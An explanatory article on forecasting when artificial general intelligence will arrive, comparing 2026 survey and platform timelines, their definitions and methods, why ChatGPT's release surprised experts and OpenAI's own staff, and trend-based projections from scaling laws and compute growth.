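# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why surprises such as ChatGPT make it hard

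## What an AGI forecast says, and what forecasters say in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but forecasting platforms, research institutes, academics who survey AI researchers, and the heads of companies trying to build it all try to estimate the date. People in the field call these forecasts timelines. Timelines shortened sharply after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. They have kept changing since, mostly toward earlier dates, and in late 2026 they still differ by decades.

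The AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of current forecasts. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Six months earlier, a standing panel of AI experts had put its median date for AGI at 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The newest large survey of AI researchers, from December 2024, gave 2042 when the question was about tasks and 2098 when it was about occupations, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it, according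 to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting dates for different events under different conditions. Telling the two apart requires a few concepts from probability.

### Reading a timeline

A forecaster's belief about when AGI will arrive is a probability distribution over dates, which a single year summarizes poorly. For example, a forecaster might give 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045, 80% by 2100, and the remaining 20% to later or never. Plotted as a running total, these probabilities form a rising curve, and the median is the date at which it reaches 50%, here 2045. Two forecasters with the same median can still disagree about what to do next year, because one may see a 25% chance of AGI within five years and the other 1%.

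The hazard rate is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. A constant hazard of 5% a year gives a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, within ten years, and a median between 13 and 14 years away. If a year passes without AGI, a forecaster who still estimates the hazard at 5% will put the median date a year later.

A conditional forecast depends on a stated assumption. For example, "50% by 2040, provided no government halts development" gives no probability for a halt. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in a measure of progress, and its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If a test score has been rising by 2 points a year and a new model raises it by 20 at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

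The expert panel's figure of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panelists estimated how likely AGI is before 2100 and when it would come if it does arrive by then. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%.

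So 2050 is the median conditional on AGI arriving this century. If we treat the figures as one person's view, we can multiply each conditional probability by 0.8 to get the unconditional ones, which are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The unconditional median is the date by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 times 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so a straight line between 2050 and 2065 puts the median at about 2057 or 2058.

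This is an approximation, because the 80% and the dates summarize many people's answers separately, and the product of medians is not generally the median of the products. Still, the condition moves the headline date by about seven years, and the institute's own heading gives 2050. By the same approximation, the experts' hazard rate is a little under 2% a year until 2039 and between 2 and 3% a year for most of the time after that. Lifland and colleagues put a probability of 35 to 65% on a period of less than fourteen months.

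In the LEAP question, panelists were forecasting whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could happen some time after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute has already revised its report after an error over a question of this form. Comments under its *Introducing LEAP* credit the blogger titotal with a full account of the error.

### How the definition changes the answer

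LEAP's definition of AGI is unusually exact. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks.

Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' forecasts, uses a different definition, with four parts that include general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds this definition both too strict and too lax. Because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, a system could do most remote work and still fail the test. A system could also pass without being able to do most remote jobs, since none of the four parts requires long stretches of independent work or new scientific insight.

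Lifland and colleagues forecast when two milestones will be reached. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their forecast concentrates on SAR, but only TED-AI is close to what most people mean by AGI.

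Some forecasts don't define AGI. For example, the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ends its list of predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that nobody will be able to score this prediction a year later.

The clearest evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 1,714 researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another question, with 774 answers, was about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and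 more cheaply. The median was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

A gap of 69 years is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks, and it is not obvious what is left of any job if machines can do every task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. But both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues list several possible explanations for the gap, including that some respondents overlooked this instruction. Another is that only the HLMI question came with the assumption that science continues without major disruption. People may also picture physical work when they think of occupations but forget it when they think of tasks.

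The order of the questions may have mattered too. Before they dated FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Having just thought of a hard case, they may have been slower to say "all". (The most common type of answer, with 91 mentions, was computer and mathematical work.)

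The oddity also appears in forecasts for single occupations. 80,000 Hours notes that the median chance of AI being able to do an AI researcher's job was 5% by 2033 and 10% by 2043. Yet the researchers who estimated HLMI over the same ten and twenty years gave medians of 10% and 30%, even though HLMI includes AI research along with everything else. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain this. Many respondents seem to have had no settled view and to have formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

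### How the AI Impacts surveys reach a date

Every round of the survey starts from a list of authors, which avoids hand-picking experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, which went to 1,634 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences and drew 352 replies. In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors from six venues, and 2,778 (15%) took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organizers paid respondents and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not dominate the replies. In the 2024 round, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the organizers removed people they had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less at the venues used for the list.

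Half of the respondents say in how many years HLMI will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three answers, then take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year in which this mean reaches 50%, not the date that the middle respondent gave.

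Asking about fixed years rather than fixed probabilities changes the forecasts a great deal, though it should make no difference. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the raw answers from 2023. Among people given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years. Among people given fixed years, the median probability at 20 years was only 30%, and it took 40 years to reach 50%. After curve-fitting and averaging, Grace and colleagues report 17 years for the fixed-probabilities half of the sample and 34 for the fixed-years half. They do not know which version is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Their 2047 forecast is in effect a compromise between a date near 2040 and a date near 2057.

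The forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 90%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%, and neither describes the group very well. Averaging the years would be worse, because a few people give extremely large numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski prefers the median of the probabilities, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. When he also merges the HLMI and FAOL answers into one estimate, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

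Adamczewski also criticized the gamma curves. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it generally cannot match three points. In one of the worst fits, the curve gave a 99.98% probability within 150 years when the respondent had said 90%. These poor fits had little effect on the aggregate.

His more useful finding is that the respondents disagree widely. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of the experts gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. On FAOL by 2080 or 2100, they split into two camps, one near zero and one near certainty. With answers this far apart, a better formula would not recover a consensus date. AI Impacts itself advises treating the results as rough estimates. Because the survey's wording has stayed nearly the same, the results are probably better evidence of how the field's mood changes between rounds than of when anything will happen.

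### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date made | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would give up all its human researchers before its AI | November 2026 | Likely during 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | None stated separately |
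| Heads of leading AI companies (Sarma and colleagues) | Varies by speaker, often undefined | Early 2026 | Within one to four years | Rarely stated |
| Metaculus (80,000 Hours) | Four-part test, including robotics | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None stated |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Dates hold only if AGI comes before 2100 |
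| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | As for the LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 | As for the LEAP experts |
| AI Impacts survey: HLMI (Portfolio) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | December 2024, published September 2026 | 50% by 2042 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey: FAOL (Portfolio) | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | December 2024, published September 2026 | 50% by 2098 | None stated |

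HLMI should be harder to reach than LEAP's system, because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP leaves out physical work and allows a system to cost five times as much. Yet the date for HLMI is eight years earlier. This may be partly because LEAP's system has to be on sale and recognized by the panel, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. But the forecasts also come from different experts who answered differently structured questions, and the AI Impacts results show how much a question's structure alone can change the forecast date.

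Company heads have the best view of the next generation of models, but their remarks need careful reading. They have money to raise, and people who doubt AI are unlikely to end up running AI companies. Their remarks also often concern something narrower or vaguer than AGI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that AI was six to twelve months from handling most software engineering from end to end, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), but that forecast covers only one profession. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new Astra model might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, but his remark was too vague to be tested.

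In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later and then earlier. In February it judged that progress was running at about two-thirds of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, and it pushed its AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032. As late as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team, gave even odds of SAR before 2029. In November METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of help from AI, and the whole team then moved its SAR forecast to 2027.

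How much weight that report deserves is disputed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the report's most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The forecast is also conditional, and its dates would no longer apply if Lifland and colleagues got the industry-wide pause they want.

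The Metaculus figure predates all this. Its median date had moved later by two years over the preceding year, and it may well have changed since.

Forecasters still disagree a good deal once definitions and conditions are settled. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organization and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought that current methods are enough, and 26.2% thought that they might be. These disagreements are about how AI progress works, and they stem from four views.

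Some people think AI progress follows trends steady enough to project a date for AGI. Others think AGI depends on decisive breakthroughs that nobody can date in advance. A third group thinks AGI is inevitable, whatever particular people choose or discover. Still others think it is far off or may never come.

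## What was surprising about ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it described as a research preview, free to anyone who created an account. People could ask it questions in ordinary language, get back essays, explanations and working computer code, and follow up on the answers. A million people signed up in the first five days.

The excitement after ChatGPT's release mixed up three surprises: what the model could do, how easy it was to use, and how many people used it. The first matters most for forecasting AGI because a model's abilities are direct evidence of progress in AI. Ease of use is largely a matter of product design, and the number of users reflects demand for the product rather than how close AI is to matching human abilities. Much of the public was surprised by what ChatGPT could do because they had never seen a language model at work, while OpenAI's staff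 knew what their models could do but badly misjudged how many people would want to use it.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. A language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on a very large amount of writing. It gains a lot of knowledge this way, but it is awkward to use because the most likely continuation of a request is not always a reply. Given a request for a poem about autumn, GPT-3 might add a request for a poem about winter, as if it were completing a teacher's worksheet. People who got good results had learned to write prompts that the answer they wanted would naturally follow, often by starting with a few worked examples.

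OpenAI's remedy was to train its models further on human judgments. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, which followed instructions better than GPT-3, according to Weights & Biases' *ChatGPT, OpenAI's Newest AI Model, Engages In Intelligent Dialogue*. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and described the steps in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022).

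OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to estimate how highly a person would rate any answer. The chatbot then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI went through this process several times.

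ChatGPT got most of its knowledge from the earlier training on text, and human feedback mainly changed how it responded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and described how excited he was to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506. OpenAI picked the example, so it probably favors the new model. The method also explains some of ChatGPT's faults. The reinforcement stage had no source of truth to check answers against, which made it hard to stop the model from writing plausible nonsense. The trainers tended to prefer longer answers, so the model was wordy.

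Before 30 November, outside developers could already send text to OpenAI's models and get replies through an API, a service that connects one program to another. The host of a podcast produced by OpenAI (2025), who worked at the company in 2022, recalled that GPT-3.5 had been out for months and that ChatGPT looked about the same on tests of capability. He said OpenAI had added an interface and reduced the need for careful prompting. OpenAI had also released Codex, a model for writing code. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander dates the first AI that could write standard sorting algorithms in the programming language Python to 2021.

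Developers had probably had access to most of ChatGPT's knowledge and skill for months, but not all of its conversational polish. VentureBeat reported at the launch that the older GPT-3.5 model davinci-002 had learned by imitating human-written examples and highly rated model answers, whereas the brand-new davinci-003 had gone through RLHF.

If this is right, a chart of AI capability would show only a modest step at the end of November 2022. But someone who had never used the API would have encountered more than two years of progress since GPT-3 all at once, and could easily have mistaken their new access to it for a sudden jump in capability.

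### What OpenAI's staff expected

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 *Forbes* report that the company shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told *Forbes* that nobody at the company had thought the chatbot was really useful. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations, though he added that language interfaces were going to be a big deal.

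Doubts about ChatGPT lasted until the night before its release. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the 2025 podcast that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

Brockman gave his own explanation in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* in 2026. GPT-4 had finished training around August 2022, and GPT-3.5 looked so bad next to it that he could not imagine anyone wanting it. OpenAI had to pay the roughly 200 people who tested ChatGPT before its release to use it. He saw the launch mainly as a way to get the company's servers and software ready for GPT-4, which he was sure would change the world. He does not seem to have made this story up later, since Business Insider reported that about a year after the launch he had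 already written that the team expected the real excitement to come with GPT-4.

According to an *Atlantic* report that Willison (2023) quotes, some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. The real number was at least ten times that. Capital Brief reports that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

Staff kept expecting interest to fade even as they watched it grow. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalled on the podcast that on the first day he thought the dashboard was broken. On the second day he suspected a local craze among Japanese users, and on the third he accepted that ChatGPT was going viral but was sure it would die off. Several weeks after the launch, Altman said at the company's Christmas party that interest would die down. By 2026 ChatGPT had about a billion users.

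These people knew more about the model than anyone else, and they had already seen its successor. That knowledge may have been part of the problem. Chen said that people who build a model get used to its abilities so quickly that they can no longer imagine how it looks to a newcomer. Sandhini Agarwal, another OpenAI employee whom Willison quotes, said much the same in 2023.

OpenAI misjudged demand, which is not much of a reason to expect AGI sooner, because a model with the same abilities and a tenth of the users would have been just as close to AGI. But popularity can speed up later progress. Less than two months after the launch, Microsoft was reportedly about to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI (Carpenter, 2023, *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative’*). Users also supply feedback, which Chen called one of the big levers for improving the models. A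 forecaster could reasonably predict a somewhat earlier date for AGI because of the money and the feedback, but this is a different argument from saying that the model was more capable than expected.

### What other researchers thought

The best-known dismissal of ChatGPT came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. In January 2023 he said that its underlying techniques were not particularly innovative and that OpenAI was not particularly advanced compared with other labs, according to NYU Tandon's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. He said in the same talk, which Popular Science covered, that Google, Meta and half a dozen startups had very similar models.

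LeCun worked for a competitor, but he had a good case about the techniques. When ChatGPT was released, The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that DeepMind had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from human feedback and could look things up on the internet. Google had LaMDA, which had impressed one of the company's researchers so much that he thought it was sentient.

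LeCun's remark leaves out the fact that the public could not readily use most of these systems. But public access alone was not enough for success. Shortly before ChatGPT, Meta put a bot called Galactica online and quickly took it down because it produced false information. William Fedus of OpenAI later gave this as a reason his team had not expected ChatGPT to attract much attention. ChatGPT also stated falsehoods with confidence, but people used it anyway. It isn't clear how much of the difference in reception came from better training, a better interface or luck with the first week's publicity.

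Other researchers said the abilities themselves had surprised them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the "giant leap" of systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence quotes him and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Hofstadter, however, was describing years of accelerating progress in translation, question answering and poetry, not the effect of one product. The post's author, a grantmaker, had also spoken to many researchers who had used the free version of ChatGPT and were still surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning.

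These are recollections, and people who were not surprised had less reason to say so. Forecasts that researchers wrote down beforehand are better evidence.

### The milestones that experts expected to take years

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), its second survey of AI researchers, accepted answers between 12 June and 3 August 2022. ChatGPT came out less than four months later. Respondents answered questions about human-level AI and estimated when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, which AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016.

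Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened by 2023. He and two other judges decided that ChatGPT had met five milestones that no AI had met before, and he dates a sixth, the high-school history essay, to 2023. The forecast columns give the year by which the experts thought AI had a 50% chance of meeting each milestone.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in mid-2022 | Met, according to Alexander |
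|---|---|---|---|
| Sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Answer searchable but open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
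| Write an essay for a high-school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

The researchers thought that the five milestones dated 2022 in the table would take between four and ten years. For all six milestones in the table, the 2016 forecasts were closer to the truth than the ones from a few months beforehand. Alexander's explanation is that most respondents do not really calculate a date. They pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of that difficulty, such as five to ten for something moderately hard, and give about the same number whenever someone asks. This happened to give good answers in 2016 but bad ones by 2022. The forecasts only partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if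 they had a settled opinion about the date.

The forecasts look worse given how AI Impacts defined success. In the 2023 version of the survey, whose task questions were nearly identical, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that standard, several of these milestones were already feasible in mid-2022. GPT-3.5 had finished training months before, and GPT-4 was finishing training at about the time the survey closed. Few respondents could have known about GPT-4, but they could have tried the GPT-3.5 model that developers were already using.

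Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Alexander counts nine milestones that arrived earlier than the 2022 experts expected and none that arrived on time or late. But none of their forecast dates was earlier than 2024, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. Three of the nine had also been met before the survey began, including beating top poker players, which an AI did in 2019. AI Impacts kept them so the questions would match those from 2016, and respondents may reasonably have assumed that they had misunderstood something.

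A better test is how unlikely the experts thought these early arrivals were. According to Alexander, the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. With 32 milestones, well-calibrated forecasters should see about three arrive that early, and not all of those within the first year. Removing the three old milestones leaves at least five, which is still too many. But a single product met nearly all of them, so the single mistake of underestimating language models would have been enough to miss the whole group.

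The grading is also a matter of judgment, as Alexander admits. It is debatable whether ChatGPT answered factual questions better than an expert, because OpenAI's launch post warned that it sometimes made things up. The history essay is the safest example, because Planned Obsolescence judged that GPT-4 did fairly well even in college classes. The researchers also did not underestimate AI on every task. The task they expected AI to master soonest was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which no AI had done when Alexander wrote.

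Language models had beaten expectations before ChatGPT. Participants in forecasting contests had greatly underestimated how well models would score on mathematics and knowledge tests in June 2022. For people who followed such results, ChatGPT mostly continued this pattern.

### How the surveyed dates moved

AI Impacts repeated its survey in October 2023, fourteen months after the 2022 survey, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. The median date for HLMI, the question about tasks, moved from 2060 to 2047. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, it had moved only from 2061 to 2060. The median date for FAOL, the question about occupations, moved from 2164 to 2116. (AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059 and later corrected it.)

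The HLMI date moved by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48, but the two shifts are nearly the same in proportion. HLMI went from 38 years away to 24, and FAOL from 142 years away to 93, so both distances shrank by a little over a third. Respondents seem to have shortened their timelines by a similar fraction on both questions. The 48-year shift is larger because the FAOL dates were further away to begin with, and respondents had probably thought about those dates least.

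The narrower milestones moved much less. Grace and colleagues report that 21 of the 32 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. The year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved only from 2029 to 2027. Some dates did change a lot. According to AI Impacts, the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher moved about 25 years earlier.

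The surveys can't establish that ChatGPT caused the 13-year shift, though people often attribute it to ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude also appeared between the surveys. So did two widely publicized open letters about the dangers of AI. Any of these could have changed a researcher's mind, and AI Impacts did not ask respondents what had changed theirs. A survey in February 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, would have helped to separate the effects of those two releases from each other, though not from the effects of everything else.

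The sample changed too. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to authors from two machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 to authors from six venues, some covering a wider range of specialties. If researchers in the added fields had always expected AGI sooner, the median would have moved without anyone changing their mind. The broader sample probably explains little of the shift, because the 2023 respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample wherever Grace and colleagues checked. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organizers also changed the order and flow of some questions, which is a little worrying because the format of these questions can affect the answers a lot.

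Still, the change looks real. In 2023, even the half of the sample that received the fixed-years version of the HLMI question, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both versions combined in 2022. ChatGPT was probably one of several reasons researchers came to expect faster AI progress during those fourteen months.

### How using AI shapes what people expect

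Before ChatGPT, most people's ideas about AI came from films, news reports and customer-service bots. Now they can try AI themselves, and those who do tend to expect more of it. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of these expectations, reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

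The data come from two surveys in August 2026, one of 10,980 US adults and one of 1,334 Anthropic employees, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. A further survey of the public in September put the figure for a Nobel-level discovery at 44%.

Among the public too, people with more experience of AI seem to expect more from it. The survey listed eight tasks, ranging from routine emails to the Nobel-level discovery. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work think it will be able to do at least seven of the eight in 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used it. Among Anthropic's staff the figure is 96%. This does not prove that using AI raises expectations, because people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it, and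 much more likely to take a job at an AI company.

Oddly, the two groups roughly agree about what AI can do today. About a quarter of each think a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten of the staff expect AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of US adults think AI will never be able to do it, while no more than 2% of the staff think so for any task.

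So the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve. TecnoAndroid argues that if better access to models explained the gap, the gap should also appear in judgments about the present. This is a fair point against the simplest explanation, but access could still affect what people expect from future models. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that Anthropic's employees can often try models before release and have larger budgets for using AI. They have watched one model replace another up close, and someone who has seen several large improvements in a row will naturally expect more. They also work for a company whose value depends on AI improving quickly, alongside people who believe that it will.

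People with high expectations of AI are not always more afraid of it. In a separate study, Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about job loss, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all. But among both the staff and the public, people who expect AI to take over more of their own work also expect higher unemployment.

Insiders probably know more than the public about what the next models will be able to do, so the staff's forecasts about capabilities deserve some extra weight, more than their forecasts about society do. Most of the staff expect US unemployment to be above 12% in 2030, for example, but that depends on how quickly millions of employers and workers adopt the technology. OpenAI's staff had excellent information about their model in November 2022, but their highest guess for its first week was too low by a factor of ten.

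## The view that progress follows trends that can be projected

When ChatGPT came out, the public saw more than two years of fairly steady progress at once. Many forecasters think AI generally advances steadily like this. The computing power that companies put into AI has followed regular curves for years, as have several measures of what AI can do. On this view, a famous product continues these trends and mainly surprises people who were not following them. Someone who holds this view would forecast AGI by finding a measure of progress toward it, working out how fast that measure is rising, and extending the trend.

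Forecasters most often extend METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of about 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That is more than ten doublings. According to foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the slope of the trend matters more than the latest reading, and it makes little difference whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 16. At recent rates, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 16 in less than two months.

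### Scaling laws and computing power

The most regular curves come from training. A language model's loss measures how far off its predictions of text are. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Researchers at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other five values by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can perfectly predict what a writer will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow.

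The exponents α and β were both roughly 0.3. Since 10 to the power 0.3 is about 2, a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, has about half as much removable loss. But the computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N times D, so each halving takes about a hundred times as much computing. A company can use the formula to estimate the loss of a huge model before paying to train it, but not to predict what the model will be able to do, and some abilities have seemed to appear abruptly as models grew.

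Steady progress has therefore depended on exponential growth in computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The supply of chips has grown quickly too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. According to an Epoch analysis listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, total capacity worldwide is doubling every seven months.

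Sarma and colleagues count compute trends and scaling laws among the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value. But the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than either of Epoch's rates for the supply of chips. The largest runs can't keep up that pace for long unless they use an ever larger share of the world's chips, so a forecaster who extends the trend by decades is assuming growth that probably can't happen.

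### Putting many tests on one scale

AI's capabilities are harder to chart than the resources used to build it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks (standard tests of AI) often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the next test is harder and its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so the scores can't be joined into a long trend line.

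Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability at the same time, which lets Epoch compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a newer version of the calculation that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

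Epoch found that the top score had risen nearly twice as fast since the spring of 2024 as in the two years before. Companies also released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart and colleagues say this was above the trend that reasoning models had followed before OpenAI's Astra.

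The index only partly supports the view that progress can be projected from trends. It has climbed without long pauses, but anyone who extended the line from 2022 and 2023 would have predicted much slower progress than followed.

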